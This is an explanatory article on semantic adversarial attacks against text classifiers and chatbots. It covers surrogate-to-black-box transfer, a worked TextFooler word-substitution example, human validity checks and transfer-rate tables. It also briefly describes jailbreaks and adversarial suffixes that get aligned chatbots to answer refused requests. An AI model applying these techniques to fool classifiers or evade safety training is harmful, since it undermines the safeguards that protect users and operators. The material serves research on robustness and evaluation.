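# Semantic adversarial attacks on language models and why they transfer from surrogate models to black-box targets

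## Adversarial texts, surrogate models and black-box targets

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a machine learning model gets it wrong while a person would still get it right. A semantic adversarial attack alters text by rewording it. The new sentence reads naturally and means the same as the original, but a sentiment classifier labels it differently, or a chatbot answers a request that it would otherwise refuse. Attackers often cannot see inside the model they are attacking, the *black-box target*, so they prepare the text on another model that they can run and inspect, the *surrogate*. If the text also works on the target, it has *transferred*.

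*A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that an attacker can use transfer without knowing the target's architecture, parameters or training data. Researchers first observed transfer in image models over a decade ago and still disagree about its cause.

### From pixels to words

The usual definition of an adversarial attack comes from image classification. An attacker adds a change $\delta$ to an input $x$, whose true label is $c(x)$, to make a classifier $f$ mislabel it. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, calls an attack untargeted if it achieves $f(x+\delta) \neq c(x)$, and targeted if it achieves $f(x+\delta) = \hat{y}$ for a label $\hat{y}$ the attacker chooses. A budget, most commonly $\|\delta\|_p \leq \epsilon$, keeps the change small enough to escape notice.

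Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed why such small changes can be enough. If a linear model scores an image by the product $w^\top x$, shifting every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute value of a weight and $n$ is the number of pixels. The change in score therefore grows with $n$, even though no pixel moves by more than $\epsilon$. Their fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to a neural network by adding $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$ to the input, where $J$ is the cost that training minimises. On handwritten digits, with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, it raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a deeper network to 89.4%.

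Text can't be adjusted in small numerical steps, as an image's pixels can. A sentence is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary, so "film" can become "films" or "movie" but nothing in between. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* that a reader will generally notice even one changed character, and that text has no canonical distance equivalent to the $\ell_p$ norm. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) begin *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* with the review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd". Adding an "s" to "film" flips the prediction of a classifier built on the language model BERT. The extra letter is visible, but the change counts as adversarial because it doesn't alter the reviewer's opinion of the film.

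Researchers therefore judge closeness by meaning. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025) writes the condition as $\mathcal{G}(x,\tilde{x}) \leq \epsilon$, where $\tilde{x}$ is the altered text and $\mathcal{G}$ is a proxy for the distance between the two texts. The condition has the same form as the image budget, but an $\ell_p$ norm is exact, whereas $\mathcal{G}$ can misjudge meaning. If $\mathcal{G}$ underestimates the change in meaning, an attack can count as successful even though the model may be right to change its answer. Even a perfect measure of meaning would not be enough in every case. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English, where swapping "why" for "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

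Discreteness also makes the search harder. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) identifies optimisation over discrete tokens as a central difficulty of text attacks. An attacker with full access to the model can compute a gradient, but a small step along it gives an embedding that matches no word. Word-substitution methods therefore use the gradient only to rank replacement words, or don't use it at all.

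### Three uses of the word "semantic"

In this literature, "semantic" can describe the input's meaning, the readability of the adversarial text, or the meaning of the model's output. In practice, an attack can be semantic in one of these senses but not the others.

"Semantic" most commonly refers to the input's meaning. A *semantic perturbation* changes a text's wording, syntax or phrasing and is meant to keep the text natural and its meaning intact. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) attributes the field's focus on such changes to text being discrete, and gives the example of back-translation, which means translating a sentence into another language and back and using the resulting paraphrase.

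Other authors mean that the adversarial text reads coherently, regardless of its meaning. Morris and colleagues illustrate the difference with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning but leaves the grammar intact, while replacing "compare" with "compares" breaks the grammar but preserves the meaning. Attacks on chatbots can separate meaning from coherence more sharply. An *adversarial suffix*, a string that the attacker adds to the end of a prompt, is often gibberish to a person, although the request before it is unchanged.

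The remaining use concerns the output. The issue hardly arises for a classifier, which returns a label, but a translation system or a chatbot returns text, and the attacker may want that text to contain particular words or to express a particular meaning in any words. Michel and colleagues mention attacks that plant a chosen keyword in a translation, but their own criterion is that an attack should preserve the meaning of the input and destroy the meaning of the output. They score this as $\mathcal{S} = s_{src} + d_{tgt}$, where $s_{src}$ is the similarity of the altered input to the original and $d_{tgt}$ is the relative loss in the translation's similarity to a reference translation. A score above 1 means that the attack damaged the output more than the input.

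Their French-to-English results show why both halves matter. Against a word-based recurrent network, unrestricted word substitution kept an input similarity of about 0.74 and cost the translation about 0.26, which sums to 1.00: the attack wrecked its own input as thoroughly as it wrecked the translation. Swapping letters inside a word scored about 1.10. (The similarity measure there counts shared runs of characters, which probably favours typos over synonyms.)

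### Tokens, layers and refusals

A *tokenizer* splits text into tokens before a language model processes it. Different tokenizers can split the same sentence differently, and a single typo can change the split, so Michel and colleagues re-segmented every altered sentence before giving it to their subword models. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) lists this sensitivity to tokenization, along with discreteness and semantic constraints, as a difference between language and images. A rewrite that exploits how the surrogate splits a word may not transfer to a target that splits it differently.

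Each token then becomes a vector, its *embedding*. Words with related meanings tend to have nearby embeddings, so an attacker can look for replacements among a word's neighbours. But neighbours may be only loosely related in meaning. In Michel and colleagues' model, one neighbour of the French "pourquoi" (why) was "interrogez" (interrogate).

From there the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, describe a deep network as a chain of functions,

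$$h_0 = x, \qquad h_i = f_i(\theta_i, h_{i-1}), \qquad F(x) = h_n,$$

in which each layer $f_i$, with weights $\theta_i$, turns the previous layer's output $h_{i-1}$ into a new vector $h_i$. The vector at a given layer is the model's *representation* of the text at that layer. An attacker can read the surrogate's representations but not the target's.

After pretraining a chatbot on large amounts of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, which makes it an *aligned model*. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets an aligned model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Researchers have largely studied jailbreaks separately from attacks on classifiers, which aim to produce a wrong label. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) argues against this separation on the grounds that many of these attacks share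 a structure and exploit similar flaws.

### What the attacker can see

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the white-box setting as one where the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. The attacker can compute gradients and read every activation. Few real attackers have this much access, and NIST says the main reason to study the setting is to test a system against the worst case.

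A query-based black-box attacker sees only the target's outputs. Suya and colleagues distinguish three levels of access: the predicted label alone, confidence scores for the top few classes, or scores for all classes. Full scores let the attacker see that one synonym brought the classifier closer to an error than another did, long before the label changes, whereas most attempts look identical when only the label is returned. Queries also cost money, run into rate limits and may raise suspicion, although NIST reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

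The transfer-only attacker gets no replies from the target before sending the final input. Suya and colleagues give the example of someone who writes malware to evade a victim's detector without being able to query it. They call this the most challenging setting, since the attacker has to learn everything from other sources, usually a surrogate.

Many attacks combine a surrogate with queries to the target, and Suya and colleagues call these "hybrid". For instance, an attack may start a query search from an example that already fools the surrogate, or train the surrogate on the target's answers. The label "black-box" covers hybrid attacks as well as those that use only a surrogate or only queries, and comparisons across these types can mislead. One published attack had beaten a baseline, but the paper's claim no longer held when Suya and colleagues gave that baseline surrogate models.

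### The transfer procedure

A pure transfer attack has three steps.

1. **Prepare the text on the surrogate.** Starting from an original $x$, the attacker searches for a change $\delta_x$ that makes the surrogate $f$ fail. They can use gradients, scores and as many trial runs as they can afford. Any check that the meaning has survived belongs here.
2. **Carry it over unchanged.** The attacker sends the same text to the target $f'$. If they edit it after seeing the reply, or send fifty candidates and keep whichever one works, the target has supplied information and the attack is partly query-based.
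3. **Test it on the target.** The comparison is between the target's output on the altered text and its output on the original. A target that already fails on the original tells the experimenter nothing about the perturbation.

Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, put this in a formula:

$$\Omega_X(f, f') = \left|\{x \in X : f'(x) \neq f'(x+\delta_x)\}\right|$$

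It counts the inputs in a set $X$ on which the perturbation changes the target's prediction. The surrogate $f$ determines $\delta_x$, and the target enters only when the counting starts. (For text, read $x+\delta_x$ as the rewritten sentence, since nobody literally adds anything.)

Transfer between two models need not be symmetric, so it matters which one is the surrogate. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one digit classifier normally and another partly on adversarial examples with their correct labels, a defence known as adversarial training. Adversarial examples made on the normal model gave the defended model an error rate of 19.6%, while those made on the defended model gave the normal model an error rate of 40.9%.

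### Attack success rate

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attempts that produce the output the attacker wants, but the denominator varies. Suppose an attacker rewrites 100 texts, 60 of the rewrites fool the surrogate, and 30 of those 60 also fool the target. The transfer rate is 30% if the denominator is all attempts, or 50% if it is only the rewrites that fooled the surrogate. The choice can matter a lot for text, but it makes little difference for Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, who use the second kind of denominator and tuned their attacks until nearly every example fooled the model it was made on.

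Some targets also fail on unperturbed inputs, so *ΔASR* subtracts the success rate without the perturbation from the rate with it. If a chatbot answers 10% of a set of harmful requests as written and 35% after rewording, ΔASR is 25 percentage points. Aligned models raise other measurement problems, chiefly who decides whether a response counts as a successful attack.

The larger problem is deciding what counts as a valid adversarial text. Morris and colleagues took TextFooler, a well-known word-substitution attack, kept its search procedure and tightened its checks on meaning and grammar until they matched human judgement. The success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. They also found that TextFooler's reported advantage over an older attack based on a genetic algorithm came from looser checks. With the same checks on both, the older search did better. The attack success rate (ASR) of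 a text attack is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which constraints the attack used.

### First reports of transfer

NIST traces evasion attacks to theoretical work in 1988 and studies of spam filters in 2004, so some of the earliest targets were text classifiers. Modern research began in 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues and, independently, Biggio and colleagues used gradients to construct adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term and reported, in a paper that later work dates to either 2013 or 2014, that one altered image often fooled several networks with different architectures or training data.

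Goodfellow and colleagues also found that fooled models often make the same mistake. They built adversarial digits on a deep network and tested two simpler classifiers on them. When both the deep network and the simpler classifier were wrong, a softmax classifier predicted the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, did so 54.3% of the time. Random choice among the nine wrong digits would match about 11% of the time. Quirks of individual networks are unlikely to explain that much agreement, and Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that models trained on the same task learn similar, largely linear functions. They acknowledged that this did not explain every shared error.

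Papernot, Jha and colleagues turned the observation into an attack on hosted services. Their attacker could see only the labels the target returned. They began with a small set of inputs, had the target label them, and trained a local "substitute" (their word for a surrogate) on the labelled inputs. They then generated new inputs in the directions where the substitute's output changed fastest, had the target label those too, and repeated the cycle. Adversarial examples made on the finished substitute fooled a classifier hosted by MetaMind 84.24% of the time. The rates were 96.19% against a model on Amazon's platform and 88.94% against one on Google's. This is a hybrid attack by Suya and colleagues' definitions, because building the substitute took queries, about 800 of them in the Amazon and Google tests. Someone attacking a chatbot today can often download a capable open model instead of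 building a substitute.

In a follow-up, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow measured how well adversarial examples transfer within and between kinds of model, again on handwritten digits. When models of the same kind were trained on separate portions of the data, more than 94% of adversarial examples transferred between logistic regression models and at least 49% between deep networks. Transfer between different kinds of model varied widely. Decision trees misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of the examples, depending on the model used to create them, while the deep network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%. The attacks themselves may explain part of this variation, since the changes computed on decision trees were about a tenth the size of the others.

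## How a semantic perturbation is built and checked

An attack on a text classifier starts from a text $x$ that the model $f$ labels correctly. The attacker looks for a rewrite $x'$ that meets three conditions:

$$f(x') \neq f(x), \qquad \mathrm{sim}(x, x') \geq \epsilon, \qquad \mathrm{err}(x') \leq \mathrm{err}(x).$$

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler and set the first two. The third is one way to write the grammar test that Morris and colleagues added when they tightened the attack.

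The first condition requires $f$ to give a new label. Because $f$ was right about $x$, the new label is wrong if the correct label hasn't changed. The other two conditions are meant to make it likely that the correct label stays the same.

In the second condition, sim measures how close the two texts are in meaning, and $\epsilon$ is the lowest score the attacker accepts. (In the image budget, $\epsilon$ was the largest distance allowed.) Most attacks turn each text into a vector and use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

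In the third, err counts grammatical errors, so the rewrite may not contain more of them than the original. Many attacks use a rougher test that requires only that a replacement be the same part of speech as the word it replaces.

Some attackers must also meet other constraints. Morris and colleagues discuss a cap on the number of changed characters and a requirement that readers not suspect tampering. For example, "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning of Shakespeare's line, but readers would suspect that he didn't write it. Someone distributing an illegal PDF doesn't need to avoid suspicion, because the readers already know that somebody has altered the file.

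### Word substitution, step by step

An invented film review reads, "A wonderful cast and a moving ending rescue a slight plot." It has seven content words. With 50 possible replacements for each, there are $51^7$ versions, or about 900 billion. TextFooler avoids searching them all by changing one word at a time, starting with the words that most affect the classifier's prediction. The probabilities and similarity scores in this example are also invented.

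To find out which words matter, TextFooler deletes each word in turn and measures the effect:

$$I_w = F_y(x) - F_y(x_{\setminus w}).$$

Here $F_y(x)$ is the probability the classifier gives the correct label $y$, and $x_{\setminus w}$ is the text without the word $w$. If deleting $w$ flips the prediction to another label $\bar{y}$, the score gains a second term, $F_{\bar{y}}(x_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar{y}}(x)$. With only two labels, this term equals the first, so a flip doubles the word's score.

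Suppose the classifier gives the review a 0.91 probability of being positive.

| Deleted word | P(positive) without it | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90 |
| moving | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| rescue | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| cast | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| ending | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| plot | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| slight | 0.95 | −0.04 |

"Slight" has a negative score because deleting it removes the review's only criticism and makes the review look more favourable. TextFooler drops common function words such as "a" and "and" from the ranking because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

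The attack is much weaker without the word ranking. When Jin and colleagues replaced the ranking with a random order and kept the share of changed words the same, BERT's accuracy under attack on film-review sentences rose from 11.5% to 68.3%.

For each word, TextFooler then collects up to 50 near neighbours in an embedding of synonyms as candidate replacements, removes any that are a different part of speech, and tries each remaining candidate in the sentence. It checks the new sentence's similarity to the original against a threshold, say 0.90, and runs the classifier on it.

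| Replaced word | Candidate | Sentence similarity | P(positive) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | wonderfully | – | – | rejected: wrong part of speech |
| wonderful | odd | 0.84 | 0.40 | rejected: similarity too low |
| wonderful | marvellous | 0.97 | 0.86 | allowed |
| wonderful | wondrous | 0.95 | 0.78 | allowed |
| wonderful | terrific | 0.96 | 0.67 | allowed and kept |
| moving | mobile | 0.86 | 0.61 | rejected: similarity too low |
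| moving | stirring | 0.96 | 0.55 | allowed |
| moving | affecting | 0.93 | 0.41 | allowed; flips the label |
| moving | touching | 0.95 | 0.47 | allowed; flips the label; kept |

"Odd" would have flipped the label by itself, but the sentence check correctly removed it, because an odd cast is not a wonderful one. None of the allowed replacements for "wonderful" flips the label, so the search keeps "terrific", which lowers the probability of the original label most, and then tries replacements for "moving". Two of the allowed candidates now flip the label. TextFooler takes the one with the higher sentence similarity, even though the other, "affecting", would have flipped it by a wider margin.

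The result is "A terrific cast and a touching ending rescue a slight plot." The classifier labels it negative with probability 0.53, though a reader would still consider it favourable. The attack used 20 queries: one for the original, 11 for the deletions and eight for the candidates. Real runs try more candidates, and TextFooler averaged 166 queries against BERT on film-review sentences of about 20 words.

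Jin and colleagues describe the similarity check as comparing each candidate sentence with the original, but their pseudocode compares it with the version just before the latest swap, so it is unclear which comparison the check uses. If it follows the pseudocode, small shifts in meaning could add up over several swaps without ever failing the check.

A greedy search like this never goes back to an earlier choice. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used a genetic algorithm instead. It keeps a population of 60 altered versions and scores each by the probability of the wrong label. To make a new version, it picks two parents, favouring those with high scores, takes each word at random from one or the other, and then makes one more substitution. On IMDB film reviews, this fooled a recurrent network 97% of the time, against 52% for a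 greedy search with the same substitution routine. However, Morris and colleagues found that the genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries as TextFooler's search. That would be a serious drawback against a hosted model, but on a surrogate the extra queries only take computing time.

### Where the replacements come from

Both of these attacks take their candidates from word embeddings that have undergone *counter-fitting*, an adjustment that pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart. An attacker then sets a limit on how far away a replacement may be. For vectors $u$ and $v$ of length 1,

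$$\|u - v\|^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta,$$

so a minimum cosine and a maximum distance are the same filter. A minimum cosine of 0.7, which Jin and colleagues say they used, allows a distance of up to 0.77, while 0.9 allows only 0.45. (Morris and colleagues give TextFooler's setting as 0.5, which would allow a distance of 1.)

This source is weak because it gives each word a single vector, whatever the sentence. Jin and colleagues report that their attack turned "One man shows the ransom money to the other" into "One man testify the ransom money to the other". "Show" and "testify" can be close in meaning, but not in this sentence, and the verb form is also wrong. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) lists the French "sur", the Spanish "sobre" and "Orn" among the neighbours of "On" in such an embedding. Alzantot and colleagues reduce these errors by ranking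 candidates with a language model and keeping only those that best fit the surrounding words.

A masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words, uses the context from the start. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides a word and uses BERT to predict replacements. In the paper's example, "the food was good", BERT may well predict "bad" in place of "good", which keeps the sentence fluent but reverses its meaning. BAE relies on a part-of-speech check and a sentence-similarity score to catch such cases. It can also insert new words next to existing ones.

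*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) leaves the original word visible while BERT predicts replacements. If "cat" were masked in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit the gap equally well, whereas keeping "cat" in the input steers the predictions towards related words. These can still include antonyms, so for sentiment tasks the attack filters them out with a synonym dictionary. BERT-ATTACK needs fewer changes than TextFooler. On Yelp reviews, it altered 4.1% of the words and reduced BERT's accuracy to 5.1%, while TextFooler altered 12.8% and reduced accuracy to 6.6%.

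*SemAttack* (2022) combines several sources, which it calls semantic spaces, and searches for the best combination of changes. It needs white-box access to the model on which it prepares the text. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, a robustness benchmark, describe a similar attack called CompAttack. It draws on typos, on the lexical database WordNet and on clusters of BERT embeddings, and minimises

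$$\mathcal{L}(e^*) = \|e^*\|_p + c\, g(x').$$

The first term keeps the change $e^*$ to the word embeddings small, $g$ measures how far the attack is from its goal, and $c$ sets the balance between the two. The method also keeps the change close to the permitted candidates so that the result corresponds to actual text. In one film review, CompAttack changed "bubble" to "bybble", which switched the prediction from positive to negative. Mixing sources of candidates gives the search more options but adds the errors of every source.

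Paraphrase attacks change the structure of a sentence. SCPN, from *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (2018), is a pair of neural networks trained on a large set of back-translated sentences with their parse trees. The attacker supplies a sentence and a template, which is a rough outline of the syntax they want. The first network expands the template into a full parse, and the second rewrites the sentence to fit that parse. Wang and colleagues used the ten most frequent templates in the training corpus.

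SCPN changes syntax far more than vocabulary, so it avoids many bad synonyms. But if a sentence doesn't suit the template, the network may drop or alter content to make it fit. *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack* (2024) reran SCPN and found no instructions for choosing among the ten outputs. It tried every paraphrase on the victim model and kept the one with the best scores for confusing the model and for mutual implication, meaning that the original and the paraphrase imply each other.

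Newer attacks use a large language model to rewrite the text. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) used six such models and 36 methods to alter 16,000 human-written texts, aiming to fool detectors of machine-written text. The results of such rewriting are usually fluent, but when a model rewrites a whole passage, there is no short list of swapped words to inspect, and a dropped qualification or an added detail is easy to miss.

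### Do the rewrites keep their meaning?

Alzantot and colleagues, who developed one of the early attacks, showed 100 adversarial reviews to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the responses matched the sentiment of the original. This tests only whether the sentiment stayed the same, and a review can lose much of its content and still be negative. When the volunteers compared each rewrite with its original, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different), the average was 2.23. Alzantot and colleagues call this a small difference, which seems generous for a score so close to the middle of the scale.

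Jin and colleagues asked two raters whether each TextFooler rewrite was similar to the original, ambiguous or dissimilar, counting these as 1, 0.5 and 0. The average on film reviews was 0.91.

Morris and colleagues argue that raters shouldn't be asked whether two sentences are "similar", because sentences that differ by one word look similar even if they mean opposite things. They took 100 successful examples for each combination of attack and dataset and collected ten ratings per example on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. Raters saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes preserved the original meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Morris and colleagues set the threshold at an average rating of 4.

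TextFooler's rewrites averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's averaged 2.70. The different question put to raters probably explains much of the contrast with Jin and colleagues' 0.91, but the raters and the attacked models differed too. Agreement among Morris and colleagues' raters was also weak, with only about five of the ten choosing the most common answer on average.

The rewrites did no better on grammar. The grammar checker LanguageTool found more errors than in the original text in 50% of TextFooler's rewrites and 32% of the genetic attack's. Across 3,115 examples, cases of "a" or "an" before a plural rose from 20 to 294. In a separate test with film-review sentences, people correctly judged whether a text was real or computer-altered 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

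To find stricter thresholds, Morris and colleagues asked people whether swapping one word for another generally preserves a sentence's meaning, and compared the answers with the cosine similarity of the two words. Based on this comparison, they raised the word threshold to 0.9. They then generated rewrites at five sentence thresholds, had people rate them, and chose 0.98. With both thresholds and the grammar checker in place, the average meaning scores rose to 4.18 on short film reviews, 4.06 on IMDB and 3.94 on Yelp, and TextFooler's success rate fell to under 20%.

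The word threshold accounts for most of the fall. Removing it while keeping the other checks brought the success rate back up to 53–87%. Removing the sentence check gave 23–45%, and removing the grammar check made almost no difference. So the original attack had depended heavily on replacements that people don't accept as synonyms. *Elephant in the Room* (2020) also combined automatic measures with human ratings. It found that most attacks fooled their classifiers but often produced unnatural language and failed to preserve the original label.

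### Why similarity scores miss reversed meanings

In one example from Morris and colleagues, TextFooler altered a lukewarm film review, "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable", by replacing "hardly" with "just". BERT classified the original as negative with 83.9% confidence and the altered version as positive with 99.8% confidence. This counted as a successful attack, even though the substitution removed the reviewer's point that the film wasn't memorable.

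"Hardly" and "just" are near-synonyms in "she had hardly arrived" and "she had just arrived", which may be why the embedding places them close together. The sentence check should have caught the error, and a simplified encoder shows why it might not. Suppose an encoder represents a text by the average of its $n$ word vectors. Replacing a word with vector $v$ by one with vector $v'$ moves the average by

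$$\frac{v' - v}{n}.$$

The size of the move depends on the length of the text and the distance between the two words' vectors, not on the word's role in the sentence, so replacing a negation gets no more weight than replacing an adjective. Antonyms also tend to have nearby vectors, since people use "good" and "bad" in much the same contexts, so replacing a word with its antonym tends to produce only a small move.

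Real sentence encoders do more than take an average, but TextFooler's results suggest that they have the same problem. Jin and colleagues found that the share of changed words almost entirely predicted the similarity score across their experiments, with $R^2$ values of 0.94 for classification and 0.97 for *textual entailment* (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). They concluded that both numbers are useful measures of change, but the result also means that the score added little information beyond the share of changed words.

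BAE tests this more directly by comparing two versions of its attack, one that replaces a word and one that replaces it and then inserts a second word beside it. For BERT on short film reviews, the version with insertions produced texts with a higher average similarity to the originals, 0.917 against 0.871. But human annotators recovered the original sentiment more often when the attack only replaced words, on all three datasets tested. They also rated those texts as more natural. Garg and Ramakrishnan conclude that the similarity score is a poor substitute for human evaluation.

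A changed fact can be as hard to detect as a reversed meaning. Jin and colleagues give an example from textual entailment. The premise is that a kid with a red hat is running, and the second sentence, "a kid is running", follows from it. If "kid" is replaced with "girl" in the second sentence, it no longer follows, because the kid might be a boy. A model that changes its answer from "entailment" to "neutral" is then correct, but the attack is counted as a success. In a film review, the same swap usually wouldn't change the correct label. A similarity threshold can't account for this difference because the score depends only on the original and altered texts, not the task.

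### Human filtering in Adversarial GLUE

Wang and colleagues involved people in building the benchmark itself. They applied 14 attacks to sentences from five tasks in GLUE, a standard test suite for language understanding. They used BERT, its successor RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models as surrogates.

The automatically generated rewrites then went through three filters. The first kept only rewrites made using one surrogate that also fooled the other two. The second discarded word-level rewrites that changed more than 15% of the words, which would have excluded the film review above, where two of the 11 words changed. For paraphrases, the second filter kept those with the highest BERTScore, an automatic measure of similarity.

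Crowdworkers did the final filtering. To qualify, they had to label at least 85% of a practice batch correctly. Five of them then labelled each remaining rewrite, which entered the benchmark only if at least four agreed and the majority label matched the original label.

*Adversarial GLUE* says in its abstract that around 90% of the generated examples changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but the paper's breakdown doesn't support this. The table shows what happened to the film-review rewrites that had fooled a surrogate. It includes two attacks not yet described: TextBugger, which introduces typos, and SememePSO, which finds replacement words in a database of basic units of meaning.

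| Attack | Removed: did not fool the other surrogates | Removed: too many words changed | Removed by annotators | Kept | Annotators' rejections, as a share of what they saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 64% | 11% | 16% | 9% | 63% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 67% | 12% | 11% | 10% | 52% |
| SememePSO | 59% | 15% | 17% | 9% | 65% |
| CompAttack | 54% | 20% | 13% | 13% | 50% |
| TextBugger | 65% | 22% | 3% | 10% | 22% |

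Most of the losses came from the two automatic filters, and a rewrite's failure to fool a second model doesn't show whether it kept its meaning. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the better measure of validity. On average across the five word-level attacks, annotators rejected between 53% and 71% of the rewrites that reached them, depending on the task, which is well below 90%.

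TextBugger had the lowest rejection rate on all five tasks. A misspelt word looks wrong, but readers can usually tell what it should be, which they can't do with a bad synonym. CompAttack did relatively well on film reviews, but on MNLI, a large entailment dataset, annotators rejected 83% of the CompAttack rewrites they saw.

These rates may overstate how often the attacks produce invalid examples in general, because annotators saw only rewrites that had fooled all three surrogates. This filter could raise the share of invalid examples, since a rewrite that actually turns a favourable review into an unfavourable one will change every competent classifier's answer and count as a successful transfer. For the same reason, a high transfer rate is weak evidence that an attack works unless the rewrites have been checked for changes in meaning.

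Human filtering also lets some errors through, because the annotators checked labels rather than meaning. In one published example, the model must decide whether two questions are equivalent. The original questions are about learning martial arts at 26 and at 24, so they are not equivalent. As printed, the rewritten first question is "You can learn MMA at 24?" Both questions are now about age 24, but the benchmark still labels them as different and counts the answer "equivalent" as an error.

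### Validity checks in 2025 and 2026

Recent human studies report very different results, mainly because they ask different questions. The lowest figure comes from *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025). The attack had done well on automatic measures, but human evaluators judged that only 7% of its rewrites kept the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsensical. The paper suggests that the masked language model caused many of the changes in meaning, because it proposes words that fit the context whether or not they match the original, and that deleting words produced much of the nonsense. The sample was also difficult, since it contained only fact-checking texts and 96% of the rewrites targeted a model trained to resist attacks, which probably pushed the search towards more drastic changes.

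At the other extreme, three annotators examined 300 pairs from *Beyond Global Scalars* and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and "topically faithful". Their agreement was good, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But staying on topic is a much weaker requirement than keeping the meaning, since "the film was dull" and "the film was gripping" are on the same topic but have opposite meanings.

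*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) tested whether altered statements were still realistic. 244 participants read a summary of an event and either the original or an altered version of a deceptive statement about it, then rated how realistic the statement was. They rated the altered statements as realistic as the originals. This suggests that the alterations hadn't made the statements implausible, but it doesn't show that they preserved the meaning, because two quite different statements can both be realistic accounts of the same event.

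*destroR* (2025), a study of attacks on Bangla classifiers, uses a minimum similarity between sentence embeddings to check that meaning is preserved. *destroR* acknowledges that this score can overestimate how much meaning survives in very short texts, and that people have not yet confirmed that the successful attacks kept their meaning.

A language model can also do the rating. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates meaning-preserving rewrites, has a model decide whether each pair of texts means the same. It reports the share that pass alongside the edit distance, a measure of surface change, because a rewrite that barely differs from its original would pass trivially. The model gave low marks to rewrites that put a persona or an emotional appeal before the request, which is reasonable because the added text changes the message. It also gave low marks to character-level changes, although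 *perturber* says that readers can recover the meaning. By contrast, the crowdworkers for Adversarial GLUE rejected typos less often than any other kind of word-level change.

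## Transfer between text classifiers

A rewrite that fools one classifier often fails on another, and the failure rate depends heavily on the two models. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) measured this in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier* by training 63 classifiers and testing each one's adversarial rewrites on the others.

### Transfer rates among 63 classifiers

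Sixty of the models pair one of ten networks with one of six types of input. Four of the networks are convolutional networks (CNNs), which pick out short runs of words, with one, two, four or six layers. Three are LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text one token at a time, and three are BiLSTMs, which do so in both directions. Both kinds have one, two or four layers. Four of the input types use whole words and differ in their starting embeddings, which are either random or come from GloVe, word2vec or fastText, three sets of pretrained word vectors. The fifth uses single characters, and the sixth combines words and characters through ELMo, a pretrained model whose vector for a word depends on its context. The remaining three classifiers are BERT and its relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT, which split text into pieces of words.

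Yuan and colleagues used two attacks that took synonyms from WordNet, a greedy search called PWWS and Alzantot and colleagues' genetic search. For each model, they attacked 1,000 texts and sent 500 of the successful rewrites to the other models, so the transfer rates count only rewrites that had already fooled the surrogate. The table gives the average rates for PWWS on AG News, a dataset of news items in four topics. "BERT" covers all three BERT-type models.

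| Surrogate | LSTM target | BiLSTM target | CNN target | BERT target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| BiLSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Every target is most vulnerable to rewrites from surrogates of its own architecture, but even then fewer than half transfer. Transfer also depends on direction, since rewrites from LSTMs fooled BERT-type models 19.0% of the time, while rewrites from BERT-type models fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time.

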